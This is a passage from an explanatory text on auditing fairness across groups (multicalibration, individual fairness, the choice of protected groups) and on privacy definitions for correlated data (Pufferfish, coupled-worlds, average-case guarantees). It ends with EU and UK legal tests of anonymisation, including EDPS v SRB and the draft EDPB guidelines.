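Suppose a lender records 30 yes-or-no attributes, and for each attribute, a group's description can require a yes, require a no or ignore it. The family then has 3^30 groups, or about 206 trillion. A sample of 10,000 people still gives a margin of 4.3 points for all the groups at once. The auditor therefore has enough data but not enough time, because a computer that checked a million groups per second would need about six and a half years.

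The auditor needs a faster way to find the worst group. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding this group is as hard as weak agnostic learning, a known problem in which an algorithm must find a rule that predicts labels somewhat better than chance, even if no available rule predicts them perfectly.

Any group that the lender treats unfairly provides such a rule. Suppose the lender accepts half of all applicants, and a group with a share s of the population has an acceptance rate d above the average. Someone who guesses that the lender accepted every member of the group and rejected everyone else is right with probability

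½ + 2sd.

In the gerrymandering example, Black men have s = 0.25 and d = 0.5, so this guess is right 75% of the time and wrong only about the white women. Conversely, a rule that predicts the lender's decisions better than chance identifies a group with an unusual acceptance rate.

Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no algorithm can solve every case of this learning problem in a reasonable time, even for groups as simple as combinations of yes-or-no attributes. On real data, ordinary learning methods often find good rules, and Kearns and colleagues used linear regression as their auditor. But an unfair group may exist even if such a method finds none. Similarly, if a simulated adversary fails to predict people's group from a representation, another adversary may still succeed.

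The difficulty may be greater for a regulator than for a company. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) proves that for some families of groups, training a multicalibrated predictor is easier than measuring the multicalibration error of someone else's predictor. Even a rough estimate of that error can be infeasible when a good learning algorithm for the groups is available. A regulator could avoid this by requiring swap multicalibration, a stricter version whose error can feasibly be estimated with the same learning algorithm.

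### Groups of one

The smallest possible groups contain one person each. An auditor can't estimate an error rate from one decision about one person, so a guarantee for individuals has to compare them with other people. In 2012, Dwork and colleagues proposed individual fairness, which requires a decision-maker to treat similar people similarly. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) quotes their definition. It assumes a measure d(x, y) of how different two people are for the task at hand, from 0 to 1. For yes-or-no decisions, it requires that for every two people x and y,

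|Pr[accept x] − Pr[accept y]| ≤ d(x, y).

If two applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances of getting a loan can differ by at most 10 percentage points. A lender therefore can't use a sharp cut-off that accepts one applicant and rejects another who is almost identical. It has to make some decisions at random, with probabilities that change gradually.

The strength of the guarantee depends entirely on d. The lender can do anything if d is 1 for every pair, but has to give everyone the same chance if d is 0 for every pair. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) shows how hard it is to choose values in between. Two of its job applicants each have a year of experience, but the first has a bachelor's degree and the second has a master's. If a third has a bachelor's degree and five years of experience, the employer has to decide whether the second or the third is more similar to the first, and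 by how much.

*Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (2019) calls this the most significant barrier to using the definition and proposes learning the measure from the judgments of a fair-minded human arbiter. A million applicants form about 500 billion pairs, so an arbiter can judge only a tiny sample. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) notes that such a sample can't guarantee individual fairness for all the other pairs, so it aims for a weaker guarantee.

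Hébert-Johnson and colleagues suggest that for many tasks, we could measure how different two people are by the difference in their true probabilities of an outcome, such as repaying a loan. Multicalibration is then a compromise between group and individual fairness, because it makes the scores accurate for groups but not for each person. This choice of measure is still an assumption, and it treats two people as different if past discrimination has made one of them less able to repay.

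### Comparisons with ordinary training

Correcting a model takes data that could have gone into training it, so the correction is worthwhile only if it helps more than the extra training would. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) made the first broad comparison in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, with 40,000 experiments on eight datasets. They also trained the uncorrected models on the data that the correction would otherwise have used. Models that were already well calibrated overall tended to be fairly well calibrated within groups too, so correcting them often added little.

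*Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) argues that if a simple correction for some group would make a large network more accurate, training should already have made that correction. But the theorem assumes perfect training and doesn't identify which groups a particular network will protect.

Newer methods have had better results. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes one developed at Meta. The method gives a model's predictions to a second model as an extra feature, trains the second model to correct them, and repeats this until the error on separate data stops falling. The team tested it on 11 datasets, starting each time from logistic regression, a simple model. The table shows how much each method reduced multicalibration error on average, for a few named groups and for a very large set of automatically generated ones.

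| Method | Named groups | Generated groups |
|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 54% | 56.1% |
| Method from 2025 using small decision trees | 51% | 11.9% |
| Method from Hébert-Johnson and colleagues | 36% | 1.4% |
| Isotonic regression, which ignores groups | 16% | 9.6% |

The two older multicalibration methods received the named groups as input and did much better on them than on the others. MCGrad received only the attributes that define the groups.

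Meta uses MCGrad on hundreds of models. In live tests on 27 of them, it performed significantly better than a standard calibration method on 24. The published measurements from Meta's systems cover accuracy and overall calibration, not errors within groups, so they are stronger evidence that the method is useful to Meta than that it protects anyone.

How much correction helps depends on the original model. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025), which introduced the method with small decision trees, found that correction usually reduced the error but made little difference on one dataset where the original model already did well. In *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026) prove guarantees for methods like MCGrad that hold for every group in a family, not just on average. However, they find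 that such methods still need extra data. The methods avoid sorting people into small cells at every step, but they require a more flexible model, which takes more data to train.

### Who chooses the family

The family of groups is an assumption about who might need protection, and whoever chooses it decides who gets a guarantee. Kearns and colleagues cite Facebook's hate-speech rules, which the news organisation ProPublica investigated in 2017. The rules protected a group only if every attribute defining it was on a list that included race, sex and religion. Age was not on the list, so the rules protected white men but not Black children, as ProPublica reported in its headline.

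A company may also choose a family of groups because it suits the algorithm. *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (2025) criticises groups defined by weighted sums of attributes, like those in the crime experiment, because they are harder to interpret than combinations such as "women over 60". Members of a weighted-sum group may not even recognise that they belong to it.

Tax and colleagues report that engineers often struggle to name the groups they want to protect, and that the right list can change with the law or company policy. With MCGrad they only have to name attributes, which makes it harder to overlook a combination of them. But someone still has to choose the attributes, and the data have to include them. *Learning With Multi-Group Guarantees For Clusterable Subpopulations* (2024) notes that an earlier approach assumes recorded features can approximate marginalised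 groups. If a bank doesn't record disability and nothing else in its data indicates it, no family can include disabled applicants as a group.

Even when the data identify a group, the decision-maker may not be free to use that information. *A Unifying Perspective on Multi-Calibration* (2023) points out that multicalibration assumes predictions can vary with group membership, which is often impractical for protected groups. An auditor might find that a lender's scores are too low for Black applicants, but the lender can't simply raise those scores if it can't take race into account.

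## An infection in a household: building a guarantee on stated assumptions

An auditor can protect only the groups that someone listed in advance. A publisher can also base a privacy guarantee on a list of which facts to protect and how the data could have arisen. An example from Kifer and Machanavajjhala shows why a hospital might need such a guarantee.

Bob lives in a household of ten, and a disease is so contagious that either all ten people have it or none do. The hospital adds Laplace noise of scale 2 (ε = 0.5) to the household's case count, which is 0 or 10, and publishes the result. A published number of 10 or more is e^(10ε) = e^5 ≈ 148 times as likely if the household is ill as if it is well. An outsider who thought Bob had a 10% chance of being ill would raise that to 94% after seeing such a number. If the household is ill, the published number is at least 10 half of the time.

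For someone who already knows the other nine results, the count can multiply the odds that Bob is ill by at most e^0.5, or about 1.65. In this household, such a person learns nothing from the count, because the nine results already show whether Bob is ill.

As in the survey of Ada and Byron, the adversary who knows less can learn more, because the outsider learns about Bob from ten records and the insider from only one. A hospital that plans for the best-informed adversary would think it had limited the factor to 1.65, but the factor for the outsider can reach 148.

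### Secrets, pairs and distributions

In *Pufferfish*, Kifer and Machanavajjhala propose a framework in which the publisher has to specify secrets, pairs of secrets, and allowed distributions. The secrets are statements that could cause harm, such as "Bob is ill". Each pair consists of two secrets that an adversary must not be able to tell apart, such as "Bob is ill" and "Bob is well". The allowed distributions describe how the data might have arisen, and each one represents the beliefs of an adversary the publisher wants to protect against.

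A mechanism M satisfies Pufferfish privacy if, for every pair of secrets s and s′, every allowed distribution θ that gives both secrets a positive probability, and every output ω,

Pr[M(Data) = ω | s, θ] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(Data) = ω | s′, θ],

and the same holds with s and s′ swapped. The probabilities come from the data as well as from M's own randomness, whereas in differential privacy they come only from M. The guarantee limits how much any of these adversaries can learn. If one of them thought s was three times as likely as s′, the release can make it at most 3e^ε times as likely.

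For the household, each of the ten people has one pair, "ill" and "well". In every allowed distribution, either all ten are ill, with some probability p, or all ten are well. The count is 10 if Bob is ill and 0 if he is well, so the noise has to hide a difference of 10. Laplace noise of scale 10/ε does this. At ε = 0.5 the scale is 20, and the outsider's probability that Bob is ill can rise from 10% to at most 15.5%.

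This noise has a standard deviation of about 28, so the published count reveals almost nothing about the household. That is unavoidable, since any accurate count would reveal whether Bob is ill. But the same noise is also enough to protect people in a count of a whole city, if no household has more than ten people and the disease doesn't spread between households, and an error of 28 barely affects a count of 30,000.

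The choice of pairs allows more specific promises. A hospital that includes the pair "Bob has cancer" and "Bob has AIDS", but not "Bob is ill" and "Bob is healthy", can reveal that Bob is ill without revealing which of the two diseases he has. An employer can choose pairs of salary ranges so that nobody can estimate Bob's salary to within $10,000.

### Allowing too much or too little

Kifer and Machanavajjhala prove that if a cautious hospital allows every possible distribution, and the secrets cover each person's presence and record, the release is useless. Any two distinct datasets differ on at least one person, say Bob. One of the allowed distributions gives each of these two datasets a probability of one half and every other dataset zero. Under that distribution, Bob's record determines the entire dataset, so the mechanism can hide his record only by making the two datasets look alike.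 Because this holds for any two datasets, the mechanism has to make all datasets look alike, and the noise again has to grow in proportion to the number of records.

At the other extreme, the hospital could allow only distributions in which people's records are independent. Kifer and Machanavajjhala prove that Pufferfish privacy is then equivalent to differential privacy, if each pair contrasts "Bob's record is in the data and has this value" with "Bob's record is not in the data". If the hospital allows even one distribution in which records depend on one another, some differentially private mechanisms reveal more than ε permits.

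The hospital that wrongly assumed independence within the household used noise of scale 2 and believed it had achieved ε = 0.5. Against the outsider, ε is actually 5, so the protection is ten times weaker than the hospital believed.

Real infections usually fall between these extremes. Ghosh and Kleinberg (2016), in *Inferential Privacy Guarantees for Differentially Private Mechanisms*, study how much a differentially private release can reveal about a person when records depend on one another. Inferential privacy, like Pufferfish, limits how much an adversary's beliefs can change. The table shows the effect of three kinds of dependence in Bob's household, all with noise of scale 2. In the middle row, each of the other nine people has a 60% chance of being ill if Bob is ill and a 40% chance if he is well.

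| How the ten results are related | Largest change in the odds | 10% can rise to |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1.65 | 15.5% |
| Weakly related | 4.0 | 31% |
| All or none | 148 | 94% |

### Less noise for weaker links

A hospital could treat each household as a single record, but this adds as much noise when the members' infections are weakly linked as when they are completely dependent. Song, Wang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *Pufferfish Privacy Mechanisms for Correlated Data*, introduced the first mechanism that works for any choice of secrets, pairs of secrets and data distributions. They illustrate it with four people who may have caught flu from one another. The table shows the probability of each number of cases when one of them, Alice, is ill and when she is not.

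| Cases among the four | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice is well | 20% | 22.5% | 50% | 7.5% | 0% |
| Alice is ill | 0% | 7.5% | 50% | 22.5% | 20% |

The Wasserstein Mechanism calculates how far probability has to move to turn the "well" row into the "ill" row. For example, the 20% at zero cases can move partly to one case and partly to two. The best arrangement moves no probability by more than two cases, so Laplace noise of scale 2/ε hides the difference between the rows. Treating the four people as one record would require a scale of 4/ε.

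In Bob's household, all the probability has to move from 0 to 10, so the same rule gives 10/ε. Song and colleagues prove that, when the aim is to hide each person's value, their mechanism never adds more noise than treating each linked group as one record would, but it can take a long time to compute. *Noise Reduction for Pufferfish Privacy*, a paper from January 2026, finds that a later method based on a different Wasserstein distance adds more noise than necessary, and proposes a better way to set the noise.

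The difference is much larger for data about one person over time. Suppose a fitness tracker records Alice's activity every minute for a week (10,080 readings), and the company wants to publish how many minutes she spent running without revealing what she was doing at 10:30 on Tuesday. At ε = 1, noise that hides one reading has a standard deviation of about 1.4 minutes, which is too little to hide a half-hour run. Noise that hides all 10,080 readings has a standard deviation of about 14,000 minutes, which is longer than the week.

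Song and colleagues' Markov Quilt Mechanism relies on the fact that readings far apart in time are nearly independent. It assumes that each reading depends on earlier ones only through the reading just before it. The publisher chooses boundary readings on either side of 10:30 and adds noise of scale

number of readings between the boundaries / (ε − influence on the boundaries).

The influence is the logarithm of the largest factor by which Alice's activity at 10:30 can change the probability of the boundary readings. If the boundaries are an hour away on each side, there are 119 readings between them. With an influence of 0.2, the scale is 119/0.8, or about 149, and the standard deviation is about 210 minutes. This is a lot for someone who runs three hours a week, but far less than 14,000 minutes.

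Advertising data have the same problem. *Making Sense of Private Advertising* (2025) recommends Pufferfish for related records because the noise becomes unmanageable if a company treats every large group of related people as one entry.

Song and colleagues prove that the guarantee weakens only gradually if an adversary's beliefs are close to a distribution on the publisher's list but don't match it. Suppose that, once Bob's status is fixed, the adversary's probabilities for every possible dataset differ from those of a listed distribution by a factor of at most 1.1. The guarantee then weakens from ε = 0.5 to at most 0.5 + 2 ln 1.1, or about 0.69. This doesn't help the hospital that assumed independence, because under all-or-none infection Bob's status determines everyone else's, and no independent distribution is close to that.

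### What happens with a second release

Under differential privacy, the ε values of repeated releases can be added to bound the total privacy loss, but under Pufferfish this doesn't always work. *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a mechanism that reveals nothing about anyone in its first release but soon exposes everyone's data completely if it is run repeatedly.

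Suppose three patients each have an independent 50% chance of being ill. The mechanism flips a coin. On heads, it publishes whether the second and third patients have the same result as the first. On tails, it publishes whether the number of ill patients is odd or even.

Suppose the true results are ill-well-ill. Heads reveals that the second patient differs from the first and the third matches the first, so the results must be either ill-well-ill or well-ill-well. These are equally likely, so each patient still has a 50% chance of being ill. Tails reveals only that the number of ill patients is even, which also leaves each patient at 50%. But together the two answers leave only ill-well-ill. On average it takes three runs to get both.

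The mechanism satisfies Pufferfish privacy with ε = 0 for a single run. It does not satisfy differential privacy for any finite ε, because changing one patient's result can make a possible answer impossible. Bai and colleagues prove that Pufferfish mechanisms must also satisfy inequalities like those in differential privacy if their ε values are to add up and continue to do so after any further processing of the outputs.

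Their solution is to use ordinary differentially private mechanisms and calculate how much Pufferfish privacy they provide. Let b be the number of entries most closely linked to Bob's secret, and let a be the logarithm of the largest factor by which the secret can change the probabilities of all the other entries. A mechanism that satisfies differential privacy with ε then satisfies Pufferfish privacy with

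b × ε + a.

For the household, b is 10 and a is 0, so a Pufferfish guarantee of 0.5 needs ε = 0.05, which gives the same noise scale of 20 as before. If the family might also infect a few neighbours, a could be 0.1, and the hospital would then need ε = 0.04 and a scale of 25. If it publishes two such counts, the combined guarantee is 0.9 instead of 1, because a is added only once.

The formula also shows how much a wrong assumption weakens the guarantee. If the hospital assumed that a was 0.1 but it is actually 0.3, the guarantee is 0.7 instead of 0.5. The hospital can allow for such errors in advance, but the allowance can be large. If its estimated probabilities could be 20% too high or too low, a rises by ln(1.2/0.8), or about 0.41. It then exceeds 0.5, so the hospital cannot prove the original guarantee with these ten entries, however much noise it adds.

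### Adversaries who are unsure of the data

Protecting the household took more noise than differential privacy requires. Many publishers want to add less, or none, because they think real adversaries know too little to exploit an exact figure. *Coupled-Worlds Privacy* (Bassily, Groce and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of Facebook publishing its users' exact average income. This violates differential privacy, but nobody could use the average to learn one user's income without very precise knowledge of millions of other users' incomes.

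Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patients, and an adversary believes that each has a 48% chance of having high blood pressure, independently of the rest. The hospital publishes the exact number who have it, 4,812. The adversary's estimate of the probability that Alice has it rises from 48% to 48.12%. Even if the adversary already knows the results of everyone except Alice and 99 others, the total typically changes that estimate by only about five percentage points. But an adversary who knows every result except Alice's can work out hers from the total.

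Noiseless privacy makes this precise by requiring an exact output to be about equally likely whatever Alice's value is, given what the adversary knows. The adversary's uncertainty about the other patients' values takes the place of added noise. The publisher can release exact statistics and use its own data to test whether the records look independent. But nobody can confirm that every adversary is as uncertain as the definition assumes.

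Coupled-worlds privacy uses the same uncertainty but compares the real release with what a simulator could produce from a "scrubbed" dataset, such as one without Alice's record. If the two look alike, the release reveals little about Alice that the scrubbed data would not. A study of smoking can therefore satisfy this definition even though it changes what people believe about every smoker. Under noiseless privacy or Pufferfish, the same study can count as a breach, even for a smoker who took no part.

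Bassily and colleagues prove that exact sums can satisfy their definition if the records are independent and vary enough. Exact tables can satisfy it too if the patients are a random sample of a larger population, the adversary is unsure of the sample's exact size, and the hospital replaces small counts with zero.

The definition depends heavily on what the publisher scrubs. If the hospital deletes only Bob's record, the simulator still has the records showing that the other nine people in his household are ill, from which it can infer that the total is 10. Publishing the household's exact count then satisfies the definition without any noise, although it reveals that Bob is ill. Bassily and colleagues account for this by allowing broader scrubbing. In one of their examples, each school wants the release to reveal no more about a student than if the whole school had withheld its data. Similarly,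 deleting the records of Bob's whole household would make the exact count fail the definition.

### From 4,812 to 4,813

Now suppose Carol joins the hospital, which then publishes a new total of 4,813. To someone unsure of the data, this number looks as harmless as the old total of 4,812. But an adversary who knows that only Carol joined, and that nobody else's result changed, can subtract the old total from the new one and be certain that she has high blood pressure.

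With Laplace noise at ε = 0.1 in each total, the odds could change by a factor of at most 1.105, because Carol's record affects only the second total. Her 48% could rise to at most 50.5%. With exact totals, the change has no limit. Publishing 4,812 made the hospital's assumption false, though it had been true until then.

Bassily and colleagues prove that two releases can be safe together if, among other conditions, the second is still private for an adversary who has seen the first. The total of 4,813 fails this test. The hospital could have discovered the problem, but only by checking every new figure against everything it had published. It would also need to know what other organisations had published, as with the two hospitals Alice visited.

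Adversaries can also create the information they need. Desfontaines's thesis, *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, distinguishes passive adversaries, who only know part of the data, from active ones, who can influence it. Suppose a hospital publishes exact counts but hides any below 10. This works well against a passive adversary, but an active one could register nine fake patients with a rare disease. If the hospital then publishes a count for that disease, at least one real patient must have it.

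### Limited beliefs, computers and targets

Another approach is to assume that adversaries have no strong suspicions about anyone. Rastogi, Suciu and Hong (2007), in *The Boundary Between Privacy and Utility in Data Publishing*, proved that a release can be both private and useful if the adversary's prior belief in every sensitive fact is small enough. If some of these beliefs are large, no useful release is private.

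The factor of 148 raises an outsider's suspicion about Bob from 10% to 94%, but it would raise a suspicion of 0.1% only to about 13%. A hospital that wanted to keep everyone below 15% could use the original noise, with scale 2, if it knew that nobody's starting suspicion exceeded 0.1%. It could perhaps use public disease rates to estimate what a typical stranger believes, but it couldn't check what Bob's colleague believes after hearing him cough all week.

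Kifer and Machanavajjhala's hedging privacy is meant to exclude only adversaries whose beliefs are clearly wrong. The publisher specifies its best model of the data. If the true count is close to what the model predicts, the mechanism can sometimes publish the exact count and certify that it is exact. If the model is poor, the mechanism adds noise. The definition offers no protection against adversaries whose models fit the data much worse than the publisher's, because their inferences are considered implausible. The mechanism therefore tests part of the assumption against the data, but the definition still treats records as independent draws, so it would not protect Bob from the outsider.

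Assumptions about limits on computing power are easier to examine. Suppose 100 hospitals want to publish their combined number of cases without showing one another their own counts. If each adds Laplace noise at ε = 0.1 to its count, the total has a standard deviation of about 141. With suitable encryption, they can compute the total together and add noise only once, which reduces the standard deviation to about 14. This assumes that nobody can break the encryption, which cryptographers can test by trying to break it. But the encryption protects only the messages between the hospitals. Anyone can read the published total, and Dwork and Naor's attack on a published release needs little computing power.

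A publisher can also assume that adversaries want only a few facts about each person. Ghazi, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms with More Granular Differential Privacy Guarantees*, note that many organisations use differential privacy with ε of 10 or more. In the worst case, an ε of 10 lets an adversary learn a yes-or-no fact with 99.995% accuracy. People informally defend such values by saying that realistic attacks are much weaker, and Ghazi and colleagues look for algorithms where this is provably true.

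They set a separate limit, ε₀, for changing one attribute of one person's record. The guarantee against an adversary interested in k attributes is about k × ε₀. For records with 20 attributes and an ε₀ of 0.5, the table shows how sure an adversary could become after starting at 50%.

| Attributes the adversary uses | Guarantee | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 62% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 82% |
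| 20 | 10 | 99.995% |

The gain in accuracy can be large. For a table that counts every combination of d yes-or-no attributes, the error falls from roughly d/ε to roughly (log d)/ε₀. With 100 attributes and equal values of ε and ε₀, the error is about 20 times smaller, ignoring constants. *Blowfish Privacy* (2013) limits the targets differently, by letting the publisher specify which values an adversary must not be able to tell apart. For example, the publisher could protect the difference between ages 34 and 35 much more strongly than the difference between 34 and 80.

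The publisher can check how strongly the attributes are related but not which ones an adversary will use. One fact about Alice may affect all 20 attributes, just as an illness affected the prescriptions and appointment dates that revealed it. An adversary who wants only that fact could then use the whole record to infer it, and the relevant guarantee would be 10 instead of 0.5.

### The case against average-case guarantees

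A guarantee that holds only for data from an assumed distribution is called an average-case guarantee. The computer scientists Thomas Steinke and Jonathan Ullman criticise such guarantees in their 2020 blog post *The Pitfalls of Average-Case Differential Privacy*. They argue that an assumption in a privacy definition is about the adversary, even if it looks like a statistical assumption about the data.

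In one example, an employer learns that two employees have expensive medical conditions. The count doesn't identify anyone until the employer finds out that it was one before you were hired. A false assumption about privacy is harder to remedy than one in a medical study, because researchers can correct the study but nobody can take back a leaked diagnosis.

An assumption can also be good enough for statistics but fail to protect someone unusual. Suppose an analyst publishes the average wealth of 100 Amazon employees who tested positive for COVID-19, after adding only enough noise to hide a typical employee. If the average is over a billion dollars, readers will guess that Jeff Bezos was one of them.

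Steinke and Ullman's strongest example works even when the assumption about the data is exactly right. Suppose a dataset contains 100 people, each with 10,000 features and a secret label. Every value is +1 or −1, independently and with equal probability. An analyst chooses a weight for each feature and asks for a weighted sum of the products of features and labels, which is close to a standard measure of how well the features predict the labels.

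For weights chosen without knowledge of the data, changing one person's record typically changes the answer by about 100, the square root of 10,000. An average-case definition therefore allows noise of about that size. Suppose the adversary knows Alice's features, though not her label, and uses them as the weights. Each of her features multiplied by itself gives 1, so she contributes +10,000 or −10,000 to the sum, depending on her label. Everyone else's contributions mostly cancel, leaving a total with a standard deviation of about 1,000. The sign of the answer therefore almost certainly reveals her label, even with noise of around 100. Differential privacy would require noise proportional to 10,000, which would stop the attack.

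The data here fit the assumed distribution perfectly, but the adversary knew more about Alice than the distribution implied. That knowledge doesn't have to be exact. If the features are genetic, a relative's data might be enough.

Steinke and Ullman recommend using assumptions about the data to prove that a release is accurate, not that it is private. If the assumptions are wrong, the estimate is poor but everyone's privacy is still protected. They say this approach has produced accurate private estimates of averages for data without fixed limits, and seems to capture many of the benefits that average-case definitions aim for.

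Defenders of such definitions have several answers, some of which predate the post. Bassily and colleagues include the adversary's outside information in the definition, so a publisher can assume that the adversary already knows many of the records. This would deal with Alice's features if the publisher thought to include them. Kifer and Machanavajjhala agree that a definition based on a single distribution is bad, and advise including every reasonable distribution. They also argue that a publisher who states no assumptions is still making them. Steinke and Ullman accept that people often make implicit assumptions about adversaries, and that these are worth making explicit.

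Desfontaines gives a practical reason to study these definitions. Election officials publish exact vote totals, and nobody would accept noise in them. People who doubt that heavily aggregated data poses a risk ask for a realistic attack, and an adversary who knows every record except one doesn't convince them. A definition that assumes a less informed adversary can explain why some exact figures are fairly safe and show that others are not. The thesis proves that a widely used kind of tool for estimating how many different people appear in several combined datasets can't be private, even under very weak assumptions about what the adversary knows.

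The criticism applies much more strongly to assumptions that remove noise than to those that add it. The hospital that used noise of scale 20 assumed that the disease stays within households. If it spreads through the whole street, the outsider may learn more about Bob than the hospital promised, but the count still satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0.05. The hospital that published 4,812 and 4,813 added no noise, so its counts had no such protection when its assumption failed.

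## The European test of anonymous data: who could realistically identify someone

In the European Union, the law determines which adversaries a hospital can ignore. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. It doesn't apply to anonymous data, so a hospital can share properly anonymised records without the law's usual restrictions.

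Whether a person is identifiable depends on who is trying to identify them and how. The GDPR counts only the "means reasonably likely to be used", so it doesn't require protection against every conceivable adversary. Courts and regulators have to decide which adversaries meet this test. An adversary like Dwork and Naor's, who has a hint computed from the raw data, rarely would.

### Coded comments about a failed bank

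In 2017 the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency responsible for failing banks, arranged the emergency sale of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. The shareholders lost their investments. The SRB later invited shareholders and creditors to comment on its preliminary decision not to compensate them. It replaced each commenter's name with a code, kept the only key linking codes to names, and sent some of the comments to Deloitte, the consultancy that had valued the bank. Lawyers call such data pseudonymised, because anyone with the key can restore the names.

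Several authors complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their comments. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees privacy in EU institutions, agreed. The SRB argued that the comments were anonymous to Deloitte, so it had not shared any personal data. The EU's General Court ruled for the SRB in 2023, but on 4 September 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) set that ruling aside in *EDPS v SRB* (2025) and sent the case back.

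The CJEU held that a personal opinion necessarily relates to its author, so the remaining question was who could identify the authors. It rejected the EDPS's view that coded data are always personal data for everyone who holds them. The same comments can be personal data for the SRB and anonymous for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify their authors.

This did not help the SRB, because the duty to inform people applies when an organisation collects their data. The SRB knew who had written the comments when it collected them, so it had to tell those people that Deloitte would receive them, whether or not Deloitte could identify the writers. A shareholder can consider this when deciding what to write only if she is told beforehand.

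### What counts as identifying someone

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, adopted its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* on 7 July 2026. The draft guidelines turn the judgment into a procedure and update an opinion from 2014.

Under the draft, identifying someone means distinguishing them from other people in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently. This doesn't require a name. If only one person on a street is wearing a black suit and walking a dog, that description identifies them. An advertising company identifies web users if it recognises their devices from one site to the next, even if it never learns who they are.

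Data is anonymous only if the probability of identifying each person in it is insignificant in practice, though it doesn't have to be zero. If a technique reliably identifies one patient in a hospital's table of 10,000, the whole table counts as personal data unless the hospital handles that patient's record separately.

Whether data is anonymous can also depend on the relationship between two organisations. Suppose a hospital sends coded records to a research institute. If the institute works independently, the records can be anonymous for it, although they remain personal data for the hospital. If the institute only analyses the records on the hospital's behalf, the hospital's perspective counts, and the records are personal data for both. Otherwise the hospital could avoid the GDPR by outsourcing the work.

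A hospital can't avoid the law by sending records through an institute that can't identify the patients itself, either. If the institute is reasonably likely to pass the records to someone who could identify the patients, they are personal data for that recipient and indirectly for the institute too. The same applies if the institute could easily hire a specialist to identify the patients.

### The list of possible adversaries

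The EDPB lists people and organisations that a publisher may have to consider, including the publisher itself, the intended recipients and rogue employees. The table shows some of the others.

| Possible adversary | Advantage |
|---|---|
| Partners, friends, colleagues and neighbours | They know facts about the person that strangers don't |
| Investigative journalists | They have research skills and an interest in public figures |
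| Domestic police and intelligence agencies | They have legal powers, money, computers and experts |
| Foreign intelligence agencies | They have similar resources and may not be subject to the same laws |
| Unethical companies | They hold large datasets and exploit legal loopholes |
| Cybercriminals | They break the law to get data that others can't |

A publisher doesn't always have to consider every kind of adversary. In an earlier case about a press release, the CJEU counted investigative journalists among the people who might identify someone because the release was meant for the press. Adversaries can also combine what they have. For example, a hacker who has a hospital's data but has never heard of Alice might identify her record with help from her brother, who knows when she was there.

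The EDPB warns publishers against relying on the common argument that nobody would bother to identify the people in their data. It notes that motives are hard to prove and can change, and that people sometimes identify others by accident or under outside pressure. A publisher can still argue that identification would cost an adversary more than it is worth, but that argument weakens as language models make searches cheaper, a trend the EDPB expects to continue.

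The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) tests anonymisation against one standard adversary, the "motivated intruder". Its 2012 code on anonymisation defines this as a reasonably competent person who wants to identify someone in the data but starts with no prior knowledge. The intruder can search the internet, libraries and public records, and can ask people who may know more. The ICO doesn't assume that the intruder has hacking skills or special equipment, or would commit a crime. It kept the test in its 2025 guidance.

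The ICO's test also assumes that someone has a motive to identify people, so a publisher can't argue that nobody would bother. It is easier to carry out than the EDPB's because a publisher can ask a competent person to try. Such a test could have revealed that the Massachusetts hospital records were vulnerable to Sweeney's attack, which used a voter roll that anyone could buy. But it could easily miss the risk from Alice's employer, who already knew she had visited both hospitals. The EDPB's list includes people like the employer, as well as criminals, but a publisher has to judge which of them are realistic threats.

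### Legal and contractual bans

A publisher can usually assume that people obey the law, so it can ignore a method of identification that the law prohibits. The EDPB makes an exception if there is evidence of a concrete risk that someone will use the method anyway. For example, nobody may be enforcing the ban, the gains may outweigh the penalties, or people may have broken similar bans before.

In one of the draft's examples, a media company wants to share data that nobody can re-identify without information on the company's own servers. The data are anonymous for a local authority, because breaking into the servers is illegal and the authority obeys the law. But hackers who intercepted the data could break into the servers and identify people. The company's security is out of date, hackers have broken into its systems before, and some possible hackers are beyond the reach of EU law. The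 data are therefore not anonymous for hackers, and the company decides to upgrade its security before testing again.

A ban in a contract carries less weight because the parties can change or ignore the contract. The EDPB therefore allows such bans only as an addition to technical protection.

The EDPB faced a difficult case of this kind before it adopted the draft. The Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law, requires Google's parent company Alphabet to share anonymised data about users' searches and clicks with rival search engines. In May 2026 the EDPB's chair, Talus (2026), sent the European Commission the Board's comments on how Alphabet should do this. *EDPB's Google search data letter clashes with its own guidance, lawyer says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Board accepted anonymisation backed by contracts, even though it described the click data as highly unique.

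The lawyer's objection is strong if individual search histories are still recognisable after the technical measures, because the contracts would then provide most of the protection. Talus calls the comments "highly contextual" and warns that the same measures might not be enough to anonymise data in other cases.

### Two ways to apply the test

The EDPB lets publishers choose between two approaches. Under the contextual approach, a publisher assesses each realistic adversary separately, considering the data it could obtain and the resources it has. Under the simplified approach, the publisher ignores these differences and asks whether re-identification is possible at all.

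| Approach | Likely cause of error | Result of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual | The publisher overlooks something an adversary knows or can do | It treats personal data as anonymous |
| Simplified | The publisher overestimates what adversaries can do | It treats anonymous data as personal |

Suppose a company publishes the total it pays its engineers, €550,000 a year. An internal report shows that it has six engineers and that the five in one team earn €480,000 in total. Anyone with both figures can work out that the sixth earns €70,000. The published total therefore fails the test under the simplified approach, but under the contextual approach it fails only for people who can get the internal report, provided the report's figures aren't available elsewhere.

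The contextual approach reflects the legal standard. The simplified approach is a voluntary precaution, so a critic can't use it to prove that a publisher has broken the law. A publisher can start with the simplified approach and examine particular adversaries only if it finds a possible attack.

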